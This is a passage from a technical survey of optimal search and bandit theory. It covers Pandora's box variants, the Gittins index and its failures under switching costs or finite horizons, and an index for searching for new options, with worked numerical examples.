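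The method also works for buyers who need several items, such as the links of a network, for whom no guarantee existed before. But the 4/3 guarantee holds for costs, not prizes. Beyhaghi and Cai note in their survey that costs are often easier to approximate than prizes.

Pandora may also be able to inspect a box partially. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that a reservation-value rule stays optimal when inspection has several paid stages, if she must complete every stage before taking the prize, because each box then has a reservation value at each stage. Shaposhnik (2025) and his co-authors let her choose for each box between opening it fully and first taking a cheaper, partial look. This choice makes the problem hard again.

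### Without the right to go back

Weitzman's searcher, Pandora, can return to any prize she has found. An employer often can't, because a candidate who doesn't get an offer soon takes another job. Losing the ability to return makes no difference in the research example, because Pandora never goes back to an earlier prize there, but in other cases it reverses the optimal order.

Suppose box E holds 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 5, and box F holds 9 or nothing with equal probability. Each costs 0.1 to open. The reservation values are 9 for E and 8.8 for F, so with recall she opens E first and expects 7.11. Without recall, she expects only 5.4 if she opens E first, because nine times out of ten she finds a 5 and keeps it rather than give it up for F, which would bring 4.4 on average. If she opens F first, she expects 7.1, almost as much as with recall.

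Even when she has no say in the order, she can expect at least half as much as she would with recall and a free choice of order. According to Beyhaghi and Cai's survey, Kleinberg and colleagues first showed this. They used a *prophet inequality*, a result about a gambler who receives a series of random offers, knows the odds in advance, and must accept or refuse each offer on sight. The gambler can always average at least half as much as a prophet who foresees every offer and takes the best one.

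To apply this to boxes, let $M=\mathbb{E}[\max_i\kappa_i]$, the average of the largest capped value, which is the most Pandora could expect with recall. She sets a threshold $\tau=M/2$, skips every box whose reservation value is below $\tau$, and takes the first prize of at least $\tau$. She therefore never leaves behind a prize above its box's reservation value, so the capped values account for her fees exactly. Her expected result equals that of a gambler who is offered the capped values for free and accepts the first one of at least $\tau$.

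Let $q$ be the probability that the gambler accepts something. Accepted offers bring in at least $\tau q$, plus whatever they exceed $\tau$ by. Each offer has at least a $1-q$ chance of reaching a gambler who is still waiting, and this doesn't depend on the offer's own value. The total is therefore at least

$$\tau q+(1-q)\sum_i\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\kappa_i-\tau,0)\big]\;\ge\;\tau q+(1-q)(M-\tau)=\tau=\frac M2.$$

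When someone else sets the order, no policy without recall can guarantee more than half of the average payoff possible with recall. Suppose the first box certainly holds 1, the second holds 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, and neither has a fee. Without recall, the searcher averages 1 whether she takes the first box or continues. With recall, she would average 1.99. If the jackpot becomes larger and rarer while its expected value stays at 1, the ratio of these averages approaches one half.

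If she chooses the order herself, some fixed order is again optimal, though it needn't be the order of the reservation values, as boxes E and F show. The survey describes algorithms that come as close to the optimum as she likes. *Optimal 4-Approximation for the Correlated Pandora's Problem* (2025) also cites a 2019 result that guarantees a fifth of the optimum for a searcher without recall who can keep several prizes as long as they fit within a limited capacity.

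### Benefiting from more than one prize

Olszewski and Weber, whose student benefits from every course she tries, asked which payoffs of this kind leave a version of Pandora's rule optimal for every possible set of fees and odds. They require the payoff to rise with each prize, to ignore the order in which she found them, and to have diminishing returns. Under these conditions the rule is always optimal only for payoffs of the form

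$$u(\text{best prize})+\sum_{\text{other prizes}}f(v_i),$$

where $f$ and $u-f$ are never negative and never decrease. The best prize counts in full, and each of the others contributes a smaller benefit that doesn't depend on the rest.

The proof that the rule works in these cases adds one pull to the arm that stands for a box in Weitzman's problem. After the pull that reveals the prize, a second pays $f(v_i)$, and a third pays the remaining $u(v_i)-f(v_i)$ and ends the problem. Suppose Pandora gets a fifth of every prize she doesn't choose. Box A then pays 15.5 on average even if she doesn't choose its prize. That is more than its fee of 15, so she should open it even after finding 240 in B.

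Someone who can keep her two best prizes has a payoff outside this class, but she can still open boxes in the order of their ordinary reservation values. She stops when her second-best prize exceeds every remaining reservation value. Olszewski and Weber's version of the rule fails here because it recalculates the reservation values from the prizes in hand. Before she has found anything, no single prize would be good enough to make her stop searching, so the formula can't rank the boxes. *Optimal 4-Approximation for the Correlated Pandora's Problem* credits Singla (2018) with the general result for any fixed number of prizes. If the prizes have different sizes and must fit within a limited capacity, Singla's version of the rule guarantees half the optimum.

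### Locked boxes and batches

Sometimes Pandora has to open one box to reach another. Suppose a preliminary study costs 10, has no value of its own, and unlocks a project that costs 15 and yields 100 half the time. The project alone has a reservation value of 70, but the study and project together have a reservation value of 50, since $0.5\,(100-50)=10+15$. With 60 in hand, she shouldn't begin the study, but if she has already paid for it, she should go on to the project.

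Boodaghians and colleagues generalise this calculation to any arrangement where each locked box has exactly one box that unlocks it. Each box gets a threshold that accounts for everything behind it, and the optimal policy opens the available box with the highest threshold. When several boxes can unlock the same one, the best order may depend on what she finds. It is then NP-hard to find even a policy that collects 99.97 per cent of the optimal policy's prize at similar cost.

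The fixed-order rule can also fail when Pandora opens boxes in groups. In an example from *Batched Pandora's Box*, each batch holds at most two boxes and has a set-up cost of 10. A long shot pays 100 with probability 0.1, a safe box always pays 9, and each costs 1 to open. Neither is worth a batch of its own, but opening both together costs 12 and gives a best prize of 18.1 on average. If a third box always pays 100 and costs 91 to open, its reservation value is 9, between the long shot's 90 and the safe box's 8. A rule that batches only neighbours in the order of reservation values could then no longer pair the long shot with the safe box, and every batch it allowed would lose money.

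The best way to group the remaining boxes can depend on what the searcher has already found. A safe box is worth adding to a risky one if she has nothing in hand, but not if she already has a prize as good as the safe one. The paper proves that she can still earn at least half the optimum with groups fixed in advance, but finding such groups can be computationally hard. When a batch can hold any number of boxes, it is NP-hard even to tell whether any policy makes a profit, so no efficient algorithm can guarantee a fixed fraction of the optimum unless P = NP.

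The index rule is optimal again when boxes are reusable and give a fresh draw each time, as when someone asks a language model the same question repeatedly. In that case, the searcher finds the batch with the highest reservation value and repeats it until a result exceeds that value.

### A searcher who does not trust any odds

In all these variants Pandora knows the odds for each box. Auster and Che (2026), in *Pandora's Box Reopened*, study a searcher who doesn't, and who won't assume that the boxes are independent either. Each box holds a prize $R$ or nothing, and each fee is less than $R$. She compares her result with that of an oracle who knows where the prizes are and opens only the cheapest box that has one. Her regret is the difference, and she wants to make the largest possible expected regret as small as she can. (Maximising her worst-case payoff would be no use, because the worst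 case is that every box is empty, and she would never search.)

With one box, she should decide at random whether to open it. If $R=100$ and the fee is 20, she opens it with probability 0.8. Her expected regret is then 16 whether the box is empty ($0.8\times20$) or holds the prize ($0.2\times80$). Any other probability would increase her expected regret in one of the two cases.

With several boxes, there is always a worst case for her with at most one prize, because removing every prize except the one in the cheapest winning box leaves the oracle's result unchanged and cannot improve hers. She therefore has to guard against a single prize in whichever box she is least likely to open. Auster and Che show that she should sort the boxes by fee and divide them into blocks with similar fees. She may stop at random before entering a block, but once she enters it, she opens its boxes in random order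 until she finds the prize or has opened them all.

As in Weitzman's policy, the searcher opens boxes in order of their chance of success divided by their fee, here calculated from the worst-case odds. Her stopping rule differs because there is only one prize, so each empty box makes the others more likely to hold it. It can therefore be worth paying for a box that would lose money on its own.

When the fees are equal, all the boxes form one block if there are few enough of them. With $n$ boxes she starts to search with probability

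$$\frac{R-c}{R+\frac{n-1}{2}c}$$

as long as $R>\frac{n+1}{2}c$, and otherwise not at all. The right side of that condition is the average cost of finding a prize that is certainly in one of the boxes. Auster and Che also solve a version in which she knows that the boxes are independent and share the same chance of success, but not what that chance is. The table takes $R=100$ and $c=20$.

| Number of boxes | Chance that she opens any, if the prizes may be related in any way | Chance that she opens any, if the boxes are independent and alike |
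|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.19 |

In Weitzman's model, an extra box never makes the searcher worse off, because she can ignore it. Here it can, because it adds another place where the prize might be, and so another way to search in the wrong place. Auster and Che offer this as an explanation of *choice overload*, as in a well-known field experiment where shoppers were less likely to buy jam from a display of 24 varieties than from one of 6. They add that later reviews found the effect in some settings but not others.

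The first column of probabilities assumes that she can commit to her plan at the start. If she can't, she reconsiders after each empty box as though she faced a new, smaller problem. Even then, she opens none if there are more than a certain number of boxes.

A searcher who allows for every possible relation between the prizes misses out on a large gain if the odds turn out to be good. Suppose there are ten boxes that each cost 20 to open and each have an independent one-in-two chance of holding 100. A searcher who knew this and followed Weitzman's rule would expect a net gain of about 60. The cautious searcher opens no boxes, so she gains nothing.

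## When the payment only buys the right to try

In the Pandora's box problem, paying to open a box reveals the prize inside. Someone who pays a gym's joining fee has learned nothing yet about the gym, and after one bad visit she still can't be sure whether it is good. She needs a score for an option that she can keep testing and drop whenever she likes, such as the Gittins index.

### Defining the index

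An option's Gittins index is the sure payment per period, $\lambda$, that leaves her indifferent between taking it and pulling the option with the right to quit for $\lambda$ later. Once she quits, she never goes back, because she learns nothing about the option while she isn't using it.

Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, also writes it as a ratio. If the option is in state $x$ and its next pulls yield rewards $r_0, r_1, \dots$, then

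$$G(x)=\sup_{\tau\ge1}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\beta^t r_t\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\beta^t\big]}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the period in which she quits, and the supremum (sup) is the highest value she can reach with any quitting rule that uses only what she has seen so far. Weber illustrates this restriction with a rhyme by David Kendall in which a cook breaks it, waiting for smoke and then taking the toast out seven seconds earlier. The numerator is her discounted reward until she quits, and the denominator is the discounted time she spends. The index is therefore the best average reward per discounted period that she can get from the option.

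The two definitions agree. If she quits at $\tau$ and takes $\lambda$ from then on, she is indifferent when her discounted reward up to $\tau$ equals the sure payments she went without, and those are $\lambda$ times the denominator. (Some authors state the index as a single payoff instead of a payment per period, which multiplies it by $1/(1-\beta)$.)

The index is higher than the average reward when there is something to learn. Weber shows a table for drugs that either work or fail on each patient, with a discount factor of 0.9 and every success rate equally likely beforehand. An untried drug has an average of 0.5 and an index of 0.703. A drug with one success in three trials has an average of 0.40 and an index of 0.5163, while a drug with five successes in eleven has an average of 0.46 and an index of 0.5156. The next patient should get the drug with the worse average, since the doctor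 knows less about it. (The slides describe these two records with one more success and one more failure each, but the table already counts the prior as one of each. The ranking is the same either way.)

### Why she should always pull the highest index

Gittins's theorem covers a decision-maker who pulls one option per period forever, with a constant discount factor. The options must be independent, and each must stay unchanged while she isn't using it. Under these conditions, a policy is optimal if and only if it always pulls an option with the highest Gittins index.

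*On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits* (Weber, 1992) gives a proof that starts with a gambler who must pay a charge for every pull of one option and can quit at any time. The option's index is the highest charge she would accept, because at that charge her best plan exactly breaks even. The proof avoids the usual method of swapping the order of pulls and comparing the results.

The index changes as she plays. If it rises above the charge, she is doing well and continues. If it falls below, she would quit, so suppose that the owner then cuts the charge to the new index, which makes it just worth her while to continue. The charge is therefore always the lowest index that the option has had so far. Weber calls this the *prevailing charge*, and it never rises.

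Now give her several options, each with its own prevailing charge.

The player can't make a profit on average, however she switches between options. On any one option she can at best break even, and pausing it doesn't help. With a constant discount factor, a pause shrinks all later rewards and charges from that option by the same factor. On average, this is the same as some chance of being forced to quit at that point, which can't help her because she was already free to quit. So under any policy, her expected discounted reward is at most the expected discounted charges she pays.

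The next step is to find the most she could pay in charges. Each option has its own sequence of charges, which never rises and depends on how the option's pulls turn out but not on when she makes them. A policy only merges these sequences into one. In Weber's example, one option has charges of 10, 10, 9, 5, 5, 3 and the other 20, 15, 7, 4, 2, 2. Since later payments count for less, the total is largest when she pays the largest charges first: 20, 15, 10, 10, 9, 7, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2. She does this by always pulling the option with the highest index.

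If she follows that rule, she also breaks even, because she leaves an option only when its charge has just fallen. Her reward then equals the charges, which are as large as possible, so no other policy earns more.

The prevailing charge plays the same role in Weber's argument as the capped value does in the proof of Pandora's rule. A box's index is its reservation value before Pandora opens it and its prize afterwards, and the capped value is the lower of the two. Weber also used his argument to prove that an extra project adds less to the value of the best policy when the decision-maker already has more projects.

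### Where a one-off fee goes

The theorem applies unchanged when an option has an acquisition fee. The decision maker pays the fee on the first pull, so it counts as a negative reward in that option's own history and lowers only that option's index.

Take an option that pays 1 in every period with probability $p$ and otherwise always pays 0, with a fee of $c$. If she tries it, she pays the fee and learns at once which kind it is. She keeps a good one for ever, which is worth $1/(1-\beta)$, and after a bad one she takes the sure payment from the next period. The index is the $\lambda$ that solves

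$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\beta}=-c+\frac{p}{1-\beta}+(1-p)\,\frac{\beta\lambda}{1-\beta},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda=\frac{p-c(1-\beta)}{1-\beta+\beta p}.$$

With $p=0.2$ and $\beta=0.9$, the index is 0.714 without a fee and 0.357 with a fee of 1. She should therefore give up a sure 0.7 per period to try the option when it is free, even though it fails four times out of five. If she has to pay 1 to try it, she should refuse when she already has a sure 0.4 per period.

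The fee matters so much because she expects to use the option for only a few periods. She uses it once for certain and then, with probability 0.2, forever, which comes to $1+0.2\times9=2.8$ discounted periods on average. Her expected discounted reward is 2, so without a fee the index is 2/2.8, or 0.714. A fee of 1 lowers it to 1/2.8, or 0.357. That fee would come to only 0.1 per period if she were sure to use the option for all ten discounted periods. At a fee of 2 the index is zero. If her alternative is the sure 0.5 from the report's first example, she should pay no more than 0.6.

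With the same numbers, the gambler breaks even at a charge of 0.357 per pull. On the first pull, she pays the fee and the charge and wins 0.2 on average, for an average loss of 1.157. If the option is good, she makes 0.643 in each later period, and that prospect is worth $1.8\times0.643=1.157$ today.

The fee has a stranger effect when one pull doesn't reveal whether an option is good. Suppose an option is good with probability 0.4. A good option gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 on each pull, and a bad one never gives a reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the option's index develops as follows.

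| Record so far | Chance that it is good | Index without a fee | Index with a fee of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untried | 0.40 | 0.393 | 0.156 |
| One failure | 0.25 | 0.324 | 0.324 |
| Two failures | 0.14 | 0.239 | 0.239 |
| Three failures | 0.08 | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| Any success | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Someone with a sure payoff of 0.2 shouldn't buy this option. But if she has already bought it and it has failed twice, she should try it a third time, because she doesn't have to pay the fee again and the option's index is still 0.239. Even after one failure, the index is more than double what it was before she bought the option. This is not the sunk-cost mistake, because she ignores the money she has spent.

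The theorem still holds if the fee comes later or more than once, as long as it depends only on the option's own record. For example, the gym could charge for every visit, or charge a renewal fee after every tenth visit. The theorem fails for a membership that expires after a year whether or not she goes, because the option then changes while she is away.

### Weitzman's boxes as a special case

When a single pull reveals everything about an option, its Gittins index is Weitzman's reservation value, as Olszewski and Weber showed by treating boxes as arms. Weber extends this result to discounting by letting an opened box pay $(1-\beta)v$ on every later pull, so that its discounted payments total $v$ if the searcher keeps pulling it forever. The index, expressed as a single payoff, is then the reservation value of a box whose prize arrives after one period. The option that pays 1 or 0 forever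 differs from a box only in that it also pays on the revealing pull, which is equivalent to reducing the fee by $p$.

Chen and Urgun (2026), in *Schedules and Prioritization*, derive the same result differently. They start with a person's preferences over the ways a single project might unfold, then add the constraint that she can advance only one project per period. The index is the price per period of her time at which she is indifferent between advancing the project and putting it on hold. For a project resolved in one step, this price is again the reservation value.

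Chen and Urgun show that this still works if she doesn't trust a single set of odds and plans for the worst case, provided that she does so separately for each project. If she plans for a worst case across all projects jointly, as Auster and Che's searcher does with her boxes, the projects are no longer independent and her view of one can depend on the others.

### A fee for every return

The index rule fails when she has to pay each time she returns to an option. Banks and Sundaram proved that no score based only on the option itself is always optimal, even if the score can also depend on whether she is currently using that option.

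An example with the numbers above shows why. She is using a known option that pays 0.2 per period, worth 2 in total at a discount factor of 0.9. The untried option pays 1 per period forever with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing, and switching to it costs 1.

If she can return to the known option for free, trying the new one is worth $-1+2+0.8\times0.9\times2=2.44$, so she should try it. If returning costs 1, that value falls by $0.8\times0.9\times1=0.72$ to 1.72, so she should stay. The same untried option therefore has to score higher than the known one in the first case and lower in the second.

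The return cost can't go into the known option's score instead, because it matters only when she might come back, and that depends on what else is available. Moving permanently to a sure 0.3 that also costs 1 to reach is worth $-1+3=2$, the same as staying with the known option. She would never come back, so the return cost can't affect this comparison. The known option must therefore have the same score as the sure 0.3 whether returning is free or costs 1, which leaves no consistent score for the untried option.

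In general, Banks and Sundaram find that she is indifferent about trying the new option when the known one pays

$$\frac{p-(1-\beta)\big[c_2+(1-p)\beta c_1\big]}{1-\beta+\beta p},$$

where $c_2$ is the cost of moving to the new option and $c_1$ the cost of going back. With $c_1=0$ this is the index with an entry fee. With both costs at 1 it drops from 0.357 to 0.1.

The rule of choosing the option with the highest score can fail even if every switch costs the same. In one example, each switch costs 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.5. A decision maker's current option will pay 1 for ever with probability 3/17 and otherwise nothing. She could switch to another that will do so with probability 0.54. Comparing each option with a sure payment gives a score of 0.300 for the current option and 0.302 for the other, so under the rule she should switch immediately. But staying and switching only after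 a failure is worth about 0.592, while switching immediately is worth 0.580.

Charging her for leaving instead of arriving makes no difference. Paying a cost $d$ when she leaves is equivalent to paying $d$ when she arrives and collecting $(1-\beta)d$ in interest for each period she stays.

*A Faster Index Algorithm and a Computational Study for Bandits* describes the bandit problem with switching costs as intractable. It reports that Asawa and Teneketzis (1996) gave each option two scores, a "continuation index", which is its ordinary Gittins index, and a "switching index". These scores only partly determine the best policy.

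### A deadline, or two pulls at once

According to Banks and Sundaram, Berry and Fristedt showed in 1985 that the theorem needs geometric discounting, meaning a constant discount factor. If the discount factor stands for the chance that everything stops, this requires the strong assumption that the risk is the same in every period. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, derive discount rates from hazards such as death or the loss of the reward, which can change over time. They also cite laboratory studies in which people's discount rates fall as the delay gets longer.

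A fixed horizon is the simplest case in which the index rule can fail, and two periods are enough. Suppose there is no discounting and one pull reveals what an option will pay. A risky option pays 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0. A steady option pays 0.42 or 0.20 with equal probability. With two periods left, the sure payment per period that would make a decision maker indifferent between taking it both times and trying the option first is 0.333 for the risky option and 0.347 for the steady one, so the natural extension of the index rule starts with the steady option. That earns 0.62 on average, whereas starting with the risky option earns $0.2+0.2\times1+0.8\times0.31=0.648$.

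The rule goes wrong because an option can lose value while it goes unused. With only one period left, the steady option's score is still 0.31, but the risky option's is 0.2 because there is no time left to profit from a good result. She should use the risky one before its score falls. In the infinite problem with a constant discount factor, an option's index stays the same while it is set aside.

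In *A Marginal Productivity Index Policy for the Finite-Horizon Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, Niño-Mora handles the finite horizon by treating the time left as part of each option's state. This makes the options "restless", meaning that they change even when the decision maker isn't using them, and he designs a different index for that problem. He aims for a policy that is well founded and practical to compute.

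The theorem also fails if she can pull two options in the same period. Suppose two options pay 1 on their first pull and nothing afterwards, and a third pays 0.9 on every pull. The indices are 1, 1 and 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.9, if she pulls the two highest first and then the third in every later period, she gets a discounted total of 10.1. If she pulls the third option in every period and the other two in the first and second periods, she gets 10.9. Delaying one of the one-time rewards by a period loses only 0.1, while leaving out the third option in the first period loses 0.9.

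Scully and Terenin show that, without discounting, the index rule remains optimal for someone who must complete any fixed number of projects, as long as she advances one at a time.

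## Searching for options that cannot be picked out in advance

An employer who advertises a job pays for the advertisement before she knows who will apply, and she may get several applicants or none. In the models so far, the decision maker may not know how good an option is, but she knows which option she is paying for.

Fershtman and Pavan (2025), in *Searching for "Arms"*, add this kind of payment to the bandit problem. In each period the decision maker either uses one of the options she has or pays to search for more. A search takes the whole period and adds a random batch of new options, which she can use from the next period on. The discount factor is constant, the horizon is infinite, and she can always take an outside option worth zero.

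Each new option belongs to a *category*, which she sees when the option arrives. For a job applicant, the category might be everything on the CV. From the category, she knows how likely each level of quality is and how much each trial will reveal. She learns the rest by using the option.

The cost and results of a search can depend on earlier searches and their results. A recruiter whose first two advertisements drew nobody may conclude that few suitable people exist. She may also get better at searching with practice, or run out of places to look. But the cost and results must not depend on the calendar date or on anything she has learned by using the options she already has. The model wouldn't apply if, for example, one bad hire made her doubt everyone the next advertisement might bring.

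### How good an offer has to be

Suppose each search brings one job, whose pay per period is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The searcher sees the pay as soon as the job arrives. Each search takes one period and also costs $c$, and the discount factor $\beta$ is 0.9.

Let $x$ be the pay at which she is indifferent between keeping a job for ever and searching once more. Keeping it is worth $x/(1-\beta)$. If she searches, she pays $c$ and earns nothing this period, and from the next period on she has the better of $x$ and the new job's pay, $w$. So

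$$\frac{x}{1-\beta}=-c+\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(w,x)\big].$$

With probability $x$ the new job pays less than $x$, and she keeps $x$. Otherwise the new job pays $(1+x)/2$ on average. The expected maximum is therefore $x^2+(1-x)(1+x)/2=(1+x^2)/2$, and the equation becomes

$$x=\frac{\beta\,(1+x^2)}{2}-(1-\beta)\,c,\qquad\text{so at }\beta=0.9\qquad x=\frac{1-\sqrt{0.19+0.18\,c}}{0.9}.$$

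She accepts the first job that pays more than $x$. Each job does so with probability $1-x$, so she expects to make $1/(1-x)$ searches if she starts with nothing.

| Cost of a search | Lowest pay she accepts | Expected number of searches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.627 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 0.435 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.287 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.051 | 1.1 |

At a cost of 4.5 she stops searching altogether, because a random job a period from now is worth 4.5 to her.

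The lost period lowers her threshold nearly as much as the fee does. If a search cost 1 but took no time, her threshold would be 0.553. If it took a period but was free, the threshold would be 0.627. With both the fee and the lost period, it is 0.435.

A fee of 1 lowers the value of her search from 6.27 to 4.35. The drop is more than 1 because she may have to pay the fee several times. If she kept her old threshold of 0.627, the drop would be 2.29, so lowering the threshold saves her about 0.38.

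The equation allows for only one more search, although she can search as often as she likes. This is harmless because a disappointing search leaves her where she started, still holding $x$. She is then indifferent about searching, so the right to search again adds no value. This argument requires that the supply of jobs never changes.

### An index for the search itself

Fershtman and Pavan's main theorem holds even when the supply of new options changes with each search and the decision maker learns an option's quality only gradually. Each option she already has keeps its ordinary Gittins index, and searching has its own index, which depends only on the costs and results of past searches. In every period she should choose whichever has the highest index, and search if the search index ties with that of the best option.

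The search index therefore doesn't depend on what she has learned about the options she holds. The only way this knowledge affects her decision to search is through the index of the best of those options. Likewise, her choice between two options she holds doesn't depend on what a search might find, even if the new options would resemble one of the two more than the other.

The search index is an average payoff per discounted period, like the Gittins index, but she maximises it over more than the time to quit. She also chooses how to use the options that the search brings, and when to search again. Let $\omega$ be the record of past searches. Fershtman and Pavan prove that

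$$I^S(\omega)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{s=0}^{\tau^*-1}\beta^sU_s\mid\omega\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{s=0}^{\tau^*-1}\beta^s\mid\omega\big]}.$$

Here $U_s$ is her payoff $s$ periods from now if she follows the index policy. In any period when she searches, this payoff is the negative of the search cost. She stops at $\tau^*$, the first later period in which searching and every option found by this search or a later one have indices of at most $I^S(\omega)$. The formula is recursive because $I^S(\omega)$ also determines when she stops, so it appears on both sides.

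In the job example, a new job that pays $x$ or less ends the calculation after one period. A better job continues for ever, which adds nine discounted periods at an average pay of $(1+x)/2$. The formula then reads

$$x=\frac{-c+9\,(1-x)\,\frac{1+x}{2}}{1+9\,(1-x)},$$

which rearranges to the equation above. With a fee of 1, the expected net payoff is 2.65 over 6.08 discounted periods, or 0.435 per period.

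Jobs that pay less than the threshold affect neither the numerator nor the denominator. If every job paying less than 0.43 paid exactly 0.43 instead, the searcher's threshold at a fee of 1 would stay at 0.435. Fershtman and Pavan point out that improving the supply of options in this way can leave the decision to search unchanged, even when the searcher might end up using some of the improved options.

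### Why an index is surprising here

With an ordinary arm, the only question is how long to keep pulling it. Searching also requires the decision maker to choose in what order to try the new options, how long to give each one and when to search again, which is a bandit problem in its own right. Arms that contain such decisions usually have no index, even when the arms are independent.

Fershtman and Pavan give an example with a discount factor of 0.9. Arm 1 yields 1,000 on the first pull, which also reveals whether every later pull will yield 10 or 1. These two outcomes are equally likely. Arm 2 has two modes, and the decision maker must choose one permanently when she first uses the arm. Mode A yields 100 once and then nothing, and mode B yields 11 every time.

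She starts with arm 1. If it pays 10, using mode A once and then returning to arm 1 is worth $100+90=190$, against 110 for mode B, so she should use mode A. If it pays 1, the same plan is worth only 109, so she should use mode B. The best mode for arm 2 depends on what arm 1 pays, so she cannot choose it using a score computed from arm 2 alone. Pandora has the same difficulty when she may take a box without opening it.

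Scully and Terenin discuss a condition, due to Peter Whittle, under which an index still works for arms with choices inside them. In each state of the arm, one action must be the best way to continue regardless of what the alternative is worth, so that the alternative's value affects only whether to continue or quit. Arm 2 fails this condition because mode A is better when the alternative pays more than about 1.11 per period and mode B is better when it pays less.

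Roughly, a search passes because the best way to use the new options is to rank them by their own indices. A better alternative makes the searcher give up on them sooner, but it doesn't change the order in which she tries them. Scully and Terenin believe a proof along these lines should work for a wider class of problems, though they don't know of such a proof.

Fershtman and Pavan's own proof starts from the time it takes to use things up. Let $\kappa(v)$ be the number of periods until every index, including the search index, is at or below $v$. An option doesn't change while she leaves it alone, so $\kappa(v)$ is the sum of the times that each option and the search would take separately. They show that the index policy earns, per period,

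$$\int_0^\infty\Big(1-\mathbb{E}\big[\beta^{\kappa(v)}\big]\Big)\,dv,$$

and then that no single departure from the policy can improve on this.

The formula is easy to check if the job seeker may search only once, at a cost of 1. The search index is still 0.435. For any $v$ above that, $\kappa(v)$ and the integrand are both zero. For $v$ below it, she searches for one period. With probability $v$ the job pays no more than $v$ and the process ends, and otherwise it never ends. The integrand is therefore $1-0.9v$, and its integral from 0 to 0.435 is 0.35. Direct calculation gives the same value, $-0.1+0.9\times0.5=0.35$. With unlimited searches she earns 0.435 per period, so the right to search again is worth 0.085 per period, or 0.85 in total.

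An analyst could also use the formula to estimate the value of a better search engine. The analyst would need to know how long people with various outside options search before they leave, with the old engine and with the new one, but not what they find.

### When the supply improves or runs down

If the supply stays the same or improves with every search, the searcher never needs to go back to an option she held before. For example, suppose a job seeker holds a job paying 0.40 and each search costs 1. The search index is 0.435, so she searches. If she finds a job paying 0.30, she searches again rather than returning to the 0.40 job, because the search index is still 0.435. She would therefore lose nothing if she could not go back to earlier options.

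If the supply gets worse, the old options may be useful again. Suppose the first search costs 1 and every later one costs 2. The first search still has an index of 0.435, so she makes it. But if she finds only 0.30, the next search has an index of 0.287, and she goes back to the job paying 0.40.

When the supply is worsening, she can also judge each search as if it were her last, because any later search will be worth no more than the current one. Searching once and then keeping the better job is worth $-1+9\times0.58=4.22$ to her, against 4 for staying in the job that pays 0.40. The same shortcut works when the supply never changes, which is why the one-search equation gave the right threshold.

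It fails when the supply improves. Suppose that the first search costs 1 because she has to set up an account with an agency, and later searches are free. Someone with a job paying 0.50 would lose by searching exactly once, since that is worth 4.625 against 5. But the first search also gives her access to free searches with an index of 0.627. Its own index is

$$-0.1+0.9\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(w,\,0.627)\big]=0.527,$$

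so she should search, and she will never go back to the old job.

Fershtman and Pavan define improving and worsening supplies strictly. A supply improves only if, whatever the decision maker has found so far, the next search is at least as likely as the last one to meet any given standard for cost and finds together. If searching first gets easier with practice and later gets harder as the good options run out, search still has an index, but neither shortcut holds throughout.

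### Searching for boxes

Fershtman and Pavan also apply the theorem to a version of Weitzman's problem in which Pandora pays to find boxes as well as to open them. For example, suppose there is no discounting and each search finds one of the two boxes from Weitzman's research example, with equal probability. Box A has a reservation value of 70. Box B costs 20 to open, holds 240 one time in five, and has a reservation value of 140.

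If each search costs 4, the reservation value of searching is 100. Pandora should keep searching, opening every B and no A, until a B holds 240. This takes ten searches and five openings on average, at a total cost of 140, so her average net payoff is 100. On its own, an A is worth more than a B, but here it adds nothing. If each search costs more than 7, the reservation value of searching falls below 70, and she should open the A boxes too.

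Greminger's *Optimal Search and Discovery* (2019) also uses an index policy to solve a shopper's version of this problem. The shopper pays to discover a batch of products and immediately sees part of each one's value. She must inspect a product to learn the rest, and she can buy only what she has inspected.

In these problems the final choice ends the search, which can make an index policy suboptimal. Fershtman and Pavan show that the index policy remains optimal if, once the decision maker is allowed to commit to an option, further trials never lower the value of committing to it. This condition need not hold for options worse than the outside option. Boxes satisfy it because a prize stays the same once the decision maker has seen it.

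### Projects that arrive unasked

Operations researchers had already studied bandits whose set of options grows. Wu and Zhou (2013), in *Open Bandit Processes with Uncountable States and Time-Backward Effects*, trace the subject to work by Nash in 1973. Whittle (1981), in *Arm-Acquiring Bandits*, considered someone who divides her effort among projects while new ones keep appearing, and proved that the Gittins index policy is still optimal. She doesn't pay for the new projects and can't make them arrive sooner.

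Gideon Weiss's *Branching bandit processes* (1988) lets the arrival of new arms depend on the decision maker's choices. Pulling an arm takes time, gives a reward and produces a random number of new arms of each type, while the other arms stay unchanged. A fixed order of priority among the types is again optimal. Wu and Zhou explain that Whittle's model is the special case where every pull takes the same time. Fershtman and Pavan's model is another special case, in which searching means pulling an arm with a negative reward. That pull produces the new options and a new search arm that carries the updated record.

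The index of a branching arm counts the rewards from the arm and its descendants until all their indices have fallen below the arm's starting index. Wu and Zhou give this formula and cite a 1985 paper for a general treatment, so the recursive search index has a close forerunner in the literature on branching bandits. Fershtman and Pavan add a new proof, the treatment of categories, and the results on replacement and revisiting.

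In a branching problem, the index of one type of arm may depend on the other types. Bertsimas and Niño-Mora (1993), in *Conservation laws, extended polymatroids and multi-armed bandit problems*, contrast this with the classical bandit, where each index depends only on its own project. The search model has both kinds of index. Using an option produces no new options, so its index depends only on that option, while the search index depends on everything a search might find.

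The index rule also requires new options to arrive in a steady random pattern. If the decision maker knows that an excellent option will arrive next period whatever she does, following the rule can lead to the wrong choice now. Suppose she has one option that always pays 0.5 and an untried option that pays 1 every period with probability 0.2 and otherwise always pays nothing. The untried option's index is 0.714, so under the rule she would try it. But she will switch to the excellent option next period either way, so she should take the certain 0.5 now rather than an expected 0.2.

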